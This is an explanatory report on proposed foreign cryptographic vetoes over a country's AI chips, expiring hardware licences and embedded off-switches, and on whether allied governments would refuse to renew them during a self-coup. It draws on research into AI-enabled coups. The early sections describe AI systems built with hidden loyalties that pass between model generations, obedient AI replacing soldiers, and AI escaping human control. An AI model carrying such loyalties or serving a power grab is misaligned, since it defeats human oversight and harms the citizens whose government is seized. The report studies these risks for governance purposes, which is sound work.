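# Would Foreign Veto-Holders Cut Off AI Compute to Stop a Friendly Government's Power Grab?

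## What would a foreign veto over a country's AI compute be?

A foreign veto over AI compute is a proposed arrangement in which the advanced chips in one country run only while other governments keep approving them. Compute here means the specialised chips used to train and run advanced AI, and the data centres that house them. The host government is the government of the country where the chips are. A keyholder is a party, here usually a foreign government, whose cryptographic approval the chips need, alone or with others, in order to run. Its veto is the power to stop or limit the compute by refusing or withdrawing that approval. No country has yet put its compute under such a veto.

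Researchers developed the idea mainly to keep rival states from racing each other into disaster. It would also prevent a leader from using AI to seize power at home without the consent of the foreign keyholders whose signatures are needed to run it. This protection would fail if they kept signing, which they might do because some of the governments likely to hold keys would also be the leader's allies, customers or arms suppliers.

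### Compute and the seizure of power

Chips are easier to control than anything else that goes into AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares them with data, algorithms and finished models, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Suppliers can withhold chips because they are physical objects. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre that uses a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it, and inspectors can count the operations the chips perform. Only a handful of firms can make these chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips made in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, and restricting them would not affect phones and laptops.

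Control over compute is weaker against models that already exist, because running a few copies of a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. But seizing political power would probably take more than a few copies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) explains why. Even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, and their reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a check on would-be usurpers. AI systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking could replace these people.

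Forethought describes several ways to seize power with AI. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company might build a hidden loyalty into its systems and have each generation pass it on to the next, until the army is using some of them. Or a few people might keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to out-plan and out-hack everyone else. None of this requires a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. It does require a great deal of compute and AI well beyond the systems of April 2025, when the report came out. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, and every copy would run on hardware that somebody could, in principle, shut down.

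### Why the self-coup is the central case

"Power grab" covers several kinds of event. In a coup, soldiers or other state elites try illegally to remove the sitting leader. In a self-coup, a leader who took office lawfully tries illegally to stay in power or escape the limits of the office, for example by closing the legislature or cancelling an election. Democratic erosion, which political scientists often call backsliding, can have much the same result, but it happens through a series of small steps, many of them lawful or at least arguably so, such as packing a court, rewriting an election law or putting a broadcaster under new management.

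When officers attempt a coup, the lawful government can ask the keyholders to stop signing, and its police can cut the power to a data centre. In a self-coup, the host government is the one seizing power, and it controls, or could take control of, the switches inside the country. James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, describes a US proposal of July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a powerful model throttled or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. This power might restrain a company, but it would do little to restrain a president, who commands the department.

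Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many domestic safeguards on the way to seizing power. A foreign keyholder is harder to dismiss, which is the best reason for having one. The problem is that a foreign keyholder also has its own dealings with the leader it is supposed to stop.

Gradual erosion of democracy would be even harder for a keyholder to judge than a self-coup, which usually involves a breach that people abroad can see. A government that signs a permission every few months would find its partner slightly less democratic each time, with no obvious date on which to refuse. If keyholders would keep the chips running through a self-coup, it is hard to imagine them refusing over a court-packing law.

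### The shared start switch

The idea of requiring several parties to approve a computation goes back to Sastry and colleagues, who call it speculative and say only extreme scenarios might justify it. They imagine dividing control over a "start switch" for the largest computations. Engineers would modify the chips to start a job only after every required party had signed it with its own key, using multisignature cryptography. The parties would cast digital votes and vetoes. In a domestic version, they might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body.

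The proposed precedent is the permissive action link, a security system that requires more than one authorised person to unlock a nuclear weapon. The comparison illustrates the principle that no one should be able to act alone, but it fits less well in other respects. A nuclear weapon stays locked nearly all the time and its owner hopes never to unlock it, so the lock disrupts little. A country's data centres run day and night and its economy comes to rely on them, so locking one would interrupt everything running on it.

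Sastry and colleagues note that giving several parties a veto spreads power, by making it harder for a lone actor to take a step that affects everyone, but also gives each veto-holder considerable power. They add that a veto-holder has to know something about the computing job it is approving, while the job's owner may have good commercial or security reasons to keep the details secret. Cryptographic proofs that establish one fact about a job and reveal nothing else might help, but Sastry and colleagues present these as a topic for research.

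### How an expiring licence would work

Two linked reports of April 2025 turned the shared switch into something closer to an engineering plan. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe the hardware, and Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how states might govern it. In outline it would work like this:

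1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", through which all data entering and leaving the chip must pass. The manufacturer also loads in the public keys of the approving states. With a public key the processor can check a signature, but only the state with the matching private key can produce one.
2. The approving states sign a file, and the chip's operator installs it. The file may be a new set of rules for all chips. It may instead be an operating licence, a signed and expiring permission without which a chip stops working or works only in a limited way.
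3. A clock inside the device counts down the life of the file. Three months is the example Aarne and Petrie use, with perhaps one month for the earliest versions.
4. Before time runs out, the states sign a replacement. If they cannot agree on new rules, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the old ones.
5. If no valid signature arrives, the device locks, or it falls back to a baseline ruleset.

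The baseline is the computation that no keyholder can take away. It could include any computation on a cluster of chips that is too small and too poorly connected to the outside to do harm. It could also include particular jobs that the authorities had previously signed as safe, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place. Aarne and Petrie liken the baseline to a bill of rights. They warn that it would be very hard to build, partly because nobody could reliably force owners to install later fixes, so early versions of the system might not have one.

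To stop one country's compute and no other's, the keyholders need operating licences tied to particular devices. Rules are the same for everyone, so a keyholder that let them lapse in protest at a self-coup abroad would lock its own machines too. Petrie and colleagues class these licences as discretionary tools for responding to conduct that the hardware cannot observe, such as a self-coup. A processor cannot tell from its computations that a president has ignored a court, so somebody in a foreign ministry has to reach that conclusion and then withhold a signature. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical model of how to govern AI agents, also has the chip meter and cap computation while people away from the chip decide whether anyone has done harm. In that model, authority rests with whoever holds the signing key.

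Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designed a more tamper-resistant version of the lock. The designer scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. A block generates a random number and sends it out, and the authoriser returns a licence valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one. Each licence adds to the block's allowance, each operation uses some of it, and the block halts when the allowance reaches zero. Ten thousand blocks would take about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be.

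### Refusing to renew, and switching off

All these designs stop a chip by withholding permission rather than by sending a shutdown order, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and can block an order they expect. Petrie and colleagues conclude that not renewing permission is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely.

The drawback is that a refusal to renew takes effect only when the current licence expires. Under a three-month licence, a leader who can choose the date of a self-coup will choose the day after a renewal and have nearly three months of full computing power in which to finish. Shorter licences reduce this delay. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, long enough to outlast a broken connection. But a three-day licence must be signed about 120 times a year, and each signing is a chance for an accident or a threat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying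 Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that would expire after a set amount of computation, which an owner could make last longer by using the chips sparingly.

Non-renewal also changes the effect of doing nothing. If every keyholder must sign each renewal, a government that does nothing during a friendly government's self-coup will shut down that country's data centres, and it has to act to keep them running. In practice officials would probably automate the signing, and they would then have to step in deliberately to refuse.

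Petrie mainly considers attacks on the lock by a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend. The "ambitious" threat model is a state that openly attacks chips in its own possession. A government attempting a self-coup would fit that model, since it would have the machines in its own buildings and its best engineers working on them. A lock might delay such a government without stopping it permanently.

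### A veto over new models or over all use

Aarne and Petrie distinguish two veto systems by what states could block. The simpler one would let each bloc of states disable much of the others' AI compute. The narrower one, which is harder to build, would cover only large new deployments and training runs that go beyond existing models. They suggest that the veto could apply to research chips, while chips that only run approved models work under the baseline, so that a dispute between governments would not disrupt hospitals and banks.

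The narrow veto makes good sense for an international agreement to slow a race, but it leaves a large gap against a power grab. A leader who already has a capable model, trained with everyone's approval, needs no new training run to use it for surveillance, propaganda or command of an automated police force. If the authorities once signed that model as irrevocably safe, the baseline would protect the leader's access to it even after the licences lapsed. A veto over frontier development could therefore help only while a leader was still assembling the means to seize power. A veto over all use could take effect during the attempt, but it would also stop a great deal of innocent computing, which is one reason a keyholder might hesitate.

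Neither kind covers everything, because drones and robots can carry their own chips. Aarne and Petrie consider locks on such military machines speculative, partly because an army could replace the governed chip with an ordinary one.

### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has built the whole system. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the guarantee-processor design as conceptual and not yet available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness and puts multiparty cryptographic control of training runs in the lowest class, "speculative", with no prototype. Ansari also lists as an open question what should happen when a signatory does not respond. Hardware off-switches rank one step higher, as plausible but in need of research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years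 for development, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If work started in 2026, a working system would be ready between 2032 and 2034.

Some of the parts needed for such a veto are on the market. The H100 has secure start-up and can prove to an outside party what firmware it is running, and Intel has sold processors with features that a paid licence unlocks. The part closest to government use is location checking, which measures a signal's travel time between a chip and a trusted server. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have demonstrated it on H100s. At the start of December 2026, Nvidia said that certain cloud companies outside the United States would have to use a tool that verifies where its chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026).

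These checks serve American export controls, and they show where a chip is but don't stop it from running. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would make location checks compulsory, was still before Congress in mid-November, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill's draft avoids any language suggesting mandatory kill switches. The closest US proposal to an operating licence is Representative Bill Foster's 2025 plan, covered by Reuters, to keep chips from starting up unless they had a valid export licence. The United States would be the only keyholder, and the plan would target smugglers.

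### A tool made for rivals

Petrie and colleagues had international security in mind: terrorists with dangerous models, AI systems that escape human control, reckless military use, and a sudden shift in the balance of power. In Aarne and Petrie's account of a mutual veto, the keyholders are states that have fallen behind, and the veto gives them leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. Such a keyholder refuses to sign because its own safety is at stake. Using the same veto against a domestic power grab would extend the design and require a different motive, because the keyholder would have to give up something of its own chiefly to protect another country's constitution.

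Aarne and Petrie come close to addressing domestic power grabs when they note that whoever controls the AI systems of a largely automated military in effect controls the country, so firm guarantees about those systems could help keep an army under democratic command. They also allow that giving a large majority of states power over a single state might be a useful check on concentrated power. Yet they recommend explicitly limiting any agreement to genuine threats to international security. A self-coup in a small country would probably not qualify, but one in a leading AI power might, since Forethought argues that whoever took over such a country could eventually dominate the rest of the world. That prospect would give even a friendly keyholder a selfish reason to refuse approval.

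A veto could fail to protect against power grabs in two ways. Keyholders might keep renewing a partner's chip licenses while its government dismantled the constitution. Or they might use the veto for their own ends, such as winning a trade concession, getting a share of the technology, or bringing down a lawful government they disliked. Fear of misuse has shaped the designs more than fear of inaction. Ansari expects many states to reject remote disabling because it would concentrate geopolitical leverage in whoever controlled it. To guard against misuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that any one major state's signature could be enough to keep a chip licensed, so all of them would have to agree to disable it. That would protect a lawful government from a hostile keyholder, but it would also let a leader attempting a self-coup keep the chips running with the support of just one keyholder.

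## What would a keyholder gain and lose by refusing a friendly government?

If one keyholder's support can save a self-coup, a lot depends on how a single government weighs the choice. A simple model can illustrate this, but its numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has measured its terms for a real government.

### The decision as a model

Suppose an elected president has closed the legislature, and the operating licence for the country's chips is due for renewal. A friendly keyholder can sign or refuse. Its choice depends on five quantities:

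- *p* is the chance that refusal stops the power grab.
- *B* is the value to the keyholder of stopping it.
- *N* is the benefit of being seen to uphold the rule against power grabs.
- *L* is the cooperation the keyholder loses if the leader survives, such as military bases, intelligence or orders for chips.
- *C* is the immediate cost of refusing, such as lost sales, or disruption to the keyholder's own firms if they use the data centres.

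The keyholder refuses if

*pB* + *N* > (1 − *p*)*L* + *C*

The left side is the expected gain. The keyholder gets *B* only if the refusal works, but it gets *N* either way. On the right, it loses *L* only if the leader survives to hold a grudge, and it pays *C* whatever happens. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *L*) > *L* + *C* − *N*. As long as *B* + *L* is positive, the keyholder should refuse when *p* is above a threshold:

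*p\** = (*L* + *C* − *N*) / (*B* + *L*)

Let *B* = 10, *N* = 1, *L* = 8 and *C* = 1. Then *p\** = 8/18, or about 0.44. This keyholder values its partner's constitution somewhat more than the partnership, but would still sign unless it thought refusal had nearly an even chance of working.

The threshold rises quickly as *B* falls, with the other terms unchanged:

| Value of stopping the power grab (*B*) | Chance of success needed (*p\**) |
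|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 1.00 (never refuses) |
| −4 | 2.00 (never refuses) |

A negative *B* means the keyholder would rather the power grab succeeded. If *B* falls to −8 or below, the formula for *p\** no longer applies, but the original inequality still fails at every *p*. Even a refusal that is certain to work is worth making only if *B* exceeds *C* − *N*. *L* drops out because a leader who is sure to fall cannot take revenge.

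Governments do seem to consider such gains and losses. Von Soest and Wahman (2015) argue in *Not all dictators are equal* that Western leaders considering democratic sanctions weigh the pressure on them to act against the chance of success and what they would lose politically and economically.

### Why stopping a friend may be worth little

Bueno de Mesquita and Downs (2006), in *Intervention and Democracy*, give a reason to doubt that *B* is large for every democratic keyholder. They consider which of a target state's policies matter most to the political survival of the foreign leader who intervenes there. A democratic leader answers to voters at home, who will notice if a partner closes a military base but may never notice if it packs a court. A more democratic partner has to please its own voters, who may want the base closed. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs therefore predict that intervention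 by democracies will do little to make target states more democratic and will sometimes make them less so.

A related theory, from *A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009), explains why leaders with few supporters to satisfy sell favours cheaply. A leader's winning coalition is the group whose support keeps them in office. A leader with a large coalition has to reward it mainly with public goods, such as roads or popular policies, because there are too many people to pay one by one. If that leader makes an unpopular concession to a foreign power, it is hard to compensate everyone who dislikes it. A leader who depends on a few generals and businessmen can make the same concession, take aid in return and pass the money on to them. In this model, the leaders of both countries gain, the donor's citizens lose nothing and the recipient's citizens are worse off.

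Democracies are likely buyers in such deals. In an earlier model, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions*, 2007) found that leaders are most likely to give aid when they can extract valuable concessions and depend on a large coalition within a relatively small selectorate (the people with a say in choosing the leader).

A self-coup usually shrinks the coalition that a leader has to satisfy, which could make the leader easier to do business with. A keyholder that wants something from the host government might therefore put *B* near or below zero. The theory assumes that leaders care only about staying in office, so it probably understates *B* for governments with convictions about democracy. It also fits a country that imports its chips and wants favours from the supplier, much like an aid recipient, better than it fits a leading AI power.

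The keyholder could also sign in exchange for a concession, which is a third option. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would rarely exercise a mutual veto and would mostly use it to bargain. A leader in the middle of a self-coup would need the next licence badly and might offer a lot for it. If signing would bring the keyholder a concession worth 4, refusing would forfeit it, so *C* rises from 1 to 5 and *p\** from 0.44 to 0.67. The keyholder could demand that the leader reopen the legislature, but the leader would much rather offer a base or a mining contract, and the keyholder may well prefer those too.

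### What it costs to use a chokepoint

States have some experience of controlling things that other countries cannot do without. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) observes that networks of finance and communication tend to grow around a few heavily connected hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies have done both with SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. SWIFT developed to make banking more efficient and governments found these uses later, whereas a compute veto would be a chokepoint from the start.

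In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States used its position mainly to protect its own security against terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, and it needed suitable laws and agencies to do this. The European Union, whose financial regulation is fragmented, could use its authority over SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions, and it did so under American prodding. A keyholder would similarly need an office with the legal power to refuse a signature. Without one, it would have to settle disagreements among its ministries while the self-coup went ahead.

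Using a chokepoint also gives other countries a reason to find a way around it. After the United States cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE out of its supply chains, China's government began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman think the greater danger would come from allies, because they control some of the hubs themselves or could build credible alternatives. The sanctions scholar Edward Fishman gave a similar warning about overuse in a *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised in Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026). If a keyholder shut down a friend's data centres, its other friends would reconsider how much their own data centres depend on it.

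The keyholder would suffer this loss even if the refusal worked, so it belongs in *C*. The loss might be smaller than the sanctions cases suggest. Farrell and Newman cite a French parliamentary report that attributes Europe's acceptance of American financial pressure to "shared democratic values and indeed economic interests". Allies might therefore resent a refusal meant to stop an obvious self-coup less than one meant to win a trade dispute, and some might welcome it. But as Ansari notes, the power to disable chips would lie with a few chip-producing states, chiefly the United States, so other countries would have little reason to trust a keyholder's account of its motives.

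### How a rival supplier changes the sum

A rival supplier makes refusal less attractive in two ways. It lowers *p*, because the leader can get compute elsewhere and carry on. It also raises *L*, because a leader who survives the refusal can move the bases and the chip orders to the rival for good, so the keyholder loses a partner and its competitor gains one. If there is no rival, the leader may break off relations for a year and then come back, having nowhere else to go.

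Suppose a keyholder in the first example puts *p* at 0.5. That is just above the threshold of 0.44, so the keyholder refuses. Then a rival offers to supply the leader. If *p* falls to 0.3 and *L* rises from 8 to 12, the threshold rises to 12/22, or about 0.55, and the keyholder readily signs.

How far *p* falls depends on what the rival can deliver and how soon. Farrell and Newman note that the oil market has so many sellers that it offers no single point of control. Only a handful of companies make advanced AI chips, so chips are much easier to withhold. New data centres also take a long time to build, so a promise to build one would not help a leader whose self-coup will succeed or fail within weeks. But a rival with spare capacity could rent it out over the internet almost at once. The rival would need only enough capacity to run the models the leader already had, not to replace everything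 the leader had lost. If the rival is also a keyholder, and the rules let any one signature keep the chips running, *p* is zero.

### The case for refusing

The argument so far assumes that the leader will deliver the cooperation that makes up *L*, but a keyholder has good reasons to doubt this. A leader who readily trades away concessions will make deals with others too, and a rival can offer a better one next year. The deal also depends on one person, who may die or lose power, and the successor may hold the licences against the keyholder that signed them. A keyholder that expects only half of the promised cooperation should set *L* at 4 instead of 8, which lowers *p\** from 0.44 to 0.29.

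AI could make such a leader even less dependable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how obedient AI systems could replace the supporters a dictator needs. The leader would then have few people to pay and little use for foreign aid, but would still need the compute. In the concession theory's terms, the keyholder would be the last remaining member of the winning coalition. This would put the keyholder in a strong bargaining position, but perhaps not for long, since the leader would have good reason to break the lock or replace the chips.

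A leader with powerful AI might then become a threat to the keyholder. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI agents effectively turn capital into labour, so a country's power may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has. Aarne and Petrie describe how a lead in AI could grow as better systems speed up research into their successors. The leading country could become impossible to catch and might even find ways to neutralise other states' nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could forcibly shut down every other country's AI programme. Forethought argues that a coup in the leading AI country could be the first step to ruling the world. If so, a keyholder that renewed the usurper's licence would have helped the usurper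 take that step.

Voters and legislatures may also punish complicity. If the keyholder's parliament would open an inquiry into why ministers kept a usurper's data centres running, ministers can avoid it by refusing. The model includes this benefit in *N*. Raising *N* from 1 to 5 halves the threshold to 0.22, and if *N* exceeds *L* and *C* combined, the keyholder refuses however poor its chances. *N* has this effect because the keyholder gets the benefit even when the refusal fails. For the same reason, ministers who mainly want to be seen refusing might block a few research chips and leave the rest running.

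How much voters would care is uncertain. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, a deal with an autocrat does not harm the donor's citizens, so those who objected would have to do so on principle or because they feared the leader. A leader who sent tanks against a parliament would give them a reason to object, but one who postponed an election and cited a cyberattack might not.

### Does AI raise the stakes enough?

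In an April 2025 podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Forethought report co-author Tom Davidson doubted that other countries would rescue one whose government had fallen to a power grab. Even after military coups in weak countries without nuclear weapons, he said, foreign governments object and impose sanctions but rarely manage to restore democracy. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, replied that AI could make a new regime permanent. Governments that foresaw this would have a stronger reason to act at once, since they could not wait for the regime to weaken. Davidson doubted that permanence would matter much. He said governments responding to ordinary coups mostly think about the next decade or so, and he did not think they held back because they expected the regime to pass eventually. He agreed that a takeover of the United States would give them more motivation to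 intervene, but American military and economic power would make it far harder to reverse, and both men thought nuclear weapons would deter most governments from trying.

Davidson is probably right about how foreign ministries think, but his point about sanctions applies less well to a compute veto. Sanctions make a country poorer but leave the leader in control of the police. A veto over all use would take away the AI systems carrying out the power grab, if the lock held and the licence expired in time. So *p* could be considerably higher than the record of sanctions suggests, at least for a leader who had already replaced people with AI.

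The effect on *B* is harder to judge. Suppose a keyholder sees a 5% chance that the leader will eventually use AI to do it damage worth 1,000, and that stopping the power grab would remove this danger. This raises *B* by 50, from 10 to 60, and lowers the threshold to 0.12. A small chance of disaster can therefore justify a refusal that would probably fail. But a leader capable of such damage could also retaliate severely against a keyholder that tried and failed to stop the power grab. If *L* also rises sixfold, from 8 to 48, the threshold returns to 0.44, because *p\** depends only on the ratio of *L* to *B* when *C* and *N* are equal.

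A keyholder's gain and loss from refusing would probably rise together, because both depend on how powerful the host country is. In a modest country with imported chips, a power grab would harm the country's own people but pose only a slight danger to anyone abroad, so *B* would be much as it has always been. In a leading AI power, *B* could be enormous, but the keyholders would depend on that country for AI services and perhaps for their defence. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that countries without their own frontier models already tend to bear the risks of AI and miss most of its benefits. If a keyholder in that position refused, it could lose what access to AI it had.

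The threat can be a reason to refuse or a reason to go along, depending on whom the keyholder expects the leader to harm. A rival expects to be a target whatever it does, so it counts the danger in *B* and has good reason to refuse. A friend may hope that the leader will spare those who signed, in which case it counts much of the same danger in *L*, as a loss it would suffer if its refusal failed. AI would be enough to change a friendly keyholder's mind only if the keyholder stopped believing that friendship would protect it.

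### Why the first hours favour waiting

All of this assumes that the keyholder knows what is happening, which it often would not in the first hours of a self-coup. The president might call closing the legislature a lawful emergency measure, and some of the country's judges might agree. The attempt might also collapse without foreign help, in which case the keyholder would not need to refuse.

In the first example, *p* is 0.6, well above the threshold, so a keyholder that was certain it was seeing a self-coup would refuse. But if the president had acted lawfully, refusing would offend an innocent government, and the keyholder would lose *L* and *C* and achieve nothing. Given the risk of that mistake, the keyholder should refuse only if it is at least 76% sure that it is seeing a self-coup.

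Being able to wait means the keyholder must be even surer before refusing. Suppose one more day would settle the facts, but the leader's progress in that time would lower *p* from 0.6 to 0.5. The keyholder would still do better to wait unless it was already more than 83% sure. Officials would also find a delay easier to defend than a mistake, especially while the current licence still had weeks to run and nobody was asking them to sign anything.

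The leader would use those weeks to replace commanders, arrest opponents and look for other compute. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that in a rivalry between states, a country that is falling behind has most leverage early, before its rival's advantage has grown. If a keyholder waits until it is certain that it is dealing with a self-coup, *p* may have fallen to 0.4 by then. That is below the threshold of 0.44, so on its own calculation the keyholder would sign.

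## How consistently do states punish coups in friendly countries?

No government has yet had to decide whether to keep a usurper's chips running, but many have had to decide whether to keep supplying a country after a coup. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for American officials, counts more than 490 coups and failed attempts since 1950. Foreign governments that were sending money, weapons or military trainers could continue or stop, much as a keyholder could sign or refuse. Most of the evidence concerns soldiers who overthrew a government. They are probably easier to punish than a president who seizes power while in office, because in a military coup the keyholder's old partner is the victim rather than the culprit.

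### Which countries the West sanctions

To test their theory of how Western leaders weigh such decisions, von Soest and Wahman studied American and European Union sanctions against authoritarian states from 1990 to 2010. *Are All Dictators Equal?* (2013), the working-paper version of the study, counts a sanction as democratic if the sender's documents or statements demand something like new elections, the return of an elected leader or better protection of human rights, even if the sender has other aims too. The data cover about 2,080 country-years, each representing one country in one year. The United States had democratic sanctions in place in 267 of these (13%) and the EU in 167 (8%).

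The study uses a separate logistic regression for each sender to estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the odds that a country is under sanctions in a given year. The factors include the country's democracy score, its wealth, recent protests and its links to the sender. The model also accounts for whether the country was under sanctions the year before, since governments tend to leave sanctions in place.

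The 2015 article added coups as a trigger. According to the two scholars' summary for Good Authority, a political science website, the ousting of an elected leader raised the probability of Western sanctions in any given year by 50 percentage points. Fraudulent elections raised it by less. For comparison, at least one of the two senders had democratic sanctions in place in about one in six country-years.

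Countries with more foreign investment, and those whose foreign policy was closer to the West's, were significantly less likely to face sanctions. Zimbabwe's fraudulent election of 2002 brought sanctions, while Hosni Mubarak's lopsided victories in Egypt in the 1990s and 2000s did not. Von Soest and Wahman found that alignment with the West mattered most after weaker triggers such as disputed elections. It mattered less after military coups, which are harder to overlook even in a friendly country.

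Foreign governments could treat a self-coup as either a coup or a disputed election, depending on how the leader carries it out. Sending tanks to close the legislature looks much like a coup. A careful leader would instead postpone an election and get a court to approve, which looks more like the disputed elections that Western governments have often forgiven in friendly countries.

The estimates of friendship's effect are more mixed than the summary suggests. In the working paper, the odds of American sanctions were about 28% lower when foreign investment was higher by ten percentage points of national income. The odds of EU sanctions were about 17% higher, though the evidence for that was weak. Oil production made no clear difference to American or EU sanctions, and trade made little. Shared membership of international organisations went with more sanctions. For each organisation that a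 country shared with the United States, the odds of American sanctions were at least 60% higher. Von Soest and Wahman suggest that such countries depend more on the country imposing sanctions, so pressure is more likely to work, and that leaders who ignore abuses by an official ally face criticism at home. In the keyholder's sum, avoiding that criticism is part of *N*, the benefit of being seen to uphold the rule.

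Friendly countries do not always escape punishment for coups. Their protection seems to come from being useful to the state that would punish them, and formal ties can even make punishment more likely. A keyholder alliance might create such ties, which is a modest argument for it.

Western governments also preferred to sanction weak targets. The United States was more likely to sanction countries with low incomes and high inflation, and the EU those with many protests. Suharto's government in Indonesia had been repressive for decades, but the United States stepped up its sanctions shortly before he fell, when pressure was much more likely to appear to succeed.

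This gives less reason to expect keyholders to restrain a leading AI power. Such a country would be rich, with low inflation and a lot of foreign investment, so nearly everything that made Western sanctions less likely would apply to it. It might also have been excluded from the study, which leaves out countries that score 7.5 or more out of 10 for democracy. The estimate of 50 percentage points therefore describes what happened to Haiti, Fiji, Ivory Coast and Thailand, and applying it to a self-coup in a country that other governments depend on for AI would be a guess.

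The United States and the EU also disagreed often, though they are close allies that say much the same things about democracy. Both had democratic sanctions in place in about 104 country-years, which is 62% of the country-years in which the EU had them and less than a third of the roughly 330 in which at least one of the two did. If both had held keys and treated compute as they treated sanctions, the chips would have stopped in about 330 country-years if one refusal was enough, but in only about 104 if both had to refuse.

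### Words and penalties

*The International Community's Reaction to Coups* (Shannon, Thyne and colleagues, 2015) seems to contradict the idea that interests decide who escapes punishment. The study counted the signals that states and international organisations sent to countries where coups took place between 1950 and 2011. States reacted more to coups against democracies, and international organisations reacted more to coups in Africa and to those after the Cold War. Oil-rich countries and heavy traders did not necessarily draw more reaction than others, and Shannon and colleagues conclude that norms drive reactions more than material interests do.

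The two studies largely agree on trade and oil, since von Soest and Wahman also found little effect from either. Their evidence for favouritism comes from investment and foreign-policy alignment, while Shannon and colleagues base their case for norms on finding no effect from trade or oil. That result is hard to interpret. A government that buys a country's oil might speak up after a coup to protect its supply, or keep quiet for the same reason. If some governments do one and some do the other, the two responses can cancel out in the average, even though all of them are following their interests.

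The studies differ on wealth. Shannon and colleagues found that wealthy countries drew more signals, while von Soest and Wahman found that poor countries drew more sanctions. Some of this difference could come from the samples, because Shannon and colleagues include the Cold War and von Soest and Wahman include only authoritarian states. It would also arise if governments spoke out about the coups that got the most attention and imposed sanctions where doing so would do them little harm. Condemning a coup in a rich country is easy, but cutting off trade with that country would hurt a government's own exporters.

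Foreign signals can be supportive as well as hostile, so a study that counts them measures how much attention a coup gets, not how strongly states oppose it. The Monkey Cage's *What Can Research on Coups Tell Us About Egypt?* (2013) used the same data to follow 205 leaders who took power in coups between 1951 and 2004. Those who drew support from abroad in their first six months stayed in office longer than those who drew mainly negative reactions. The support may not have kept them there, because governments may prefer to back leaders who already look secure.

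Studies of actual penalties find more favouritism. *Credible Commitments?* (2019), by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, examines when international organisations committed to upholding democracy suspended members that broke that commitment between 1980 and 2010. It finds that fellow members shielded geopolitically important states from suspension, particularly those with a lot of oil, even though oil has no clear effect on how much governments say about a coup.

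Foreign aid is the closest parallel to compute, because a donor supplies it continually and can stop. *Coups d'État and Foreign Aid* (Masaki 2016) compares aid after successful coups with aid after failed ones. Whether a coup succeeds depends partly on luck, so aid after failed coups is a rough estimate of what donors would have given if power had not changed hands. Since the end of the Cold War, donors on average have cut aid after coups. The United States was inconsistent during the Cold War and afterwards, which Masaki attributes to its geopolitical interests outweighing its stated commitment to punishing coups. This inconsistency matters more than the average donor's response, because the United States would be the most important keyholder in almost any scheme based on today's chips.

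Even the aid record may overstate how willing states would be to cut off compute. A donor that suspends aid keeps the money, while a chip supplier that refuses a licence loses a customer. The keyholder's own companies could also lose out if they rent the same data centres. For most suppliers, *C* would therefore be higher for compute than for aid. But refusal would have a better chance of success, because a usurper who relies on AI would feel the loss of chips sooner than most juntas feel the loss of foreign aid.

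Still, withholding aid has sometimes worked. *Foreign Aid Withdrawals and Suspensions* describes how donors moved to suspend non-humanitarian financial aid to Kenya and Malawi in the early 1990s, and both governments reluctantly accepted that their monopoly on power was over. In those cases, several donors acted together, and the countries were poor and needed the money. A host government that could turn to a rival supplier would have less reason to give in.

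### What happens after self-coups

No study seems to have estimated how much a self-coup raises the chance of a penalty, as von Soest and Wahman did for coups. The nearest evidence concerns what happens to aid and elections after a self-coup. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, or about two a year. It counts only sudden, illegal moves in which the leader was directly involved, so it excludes slow and arguably lawful takeovers.

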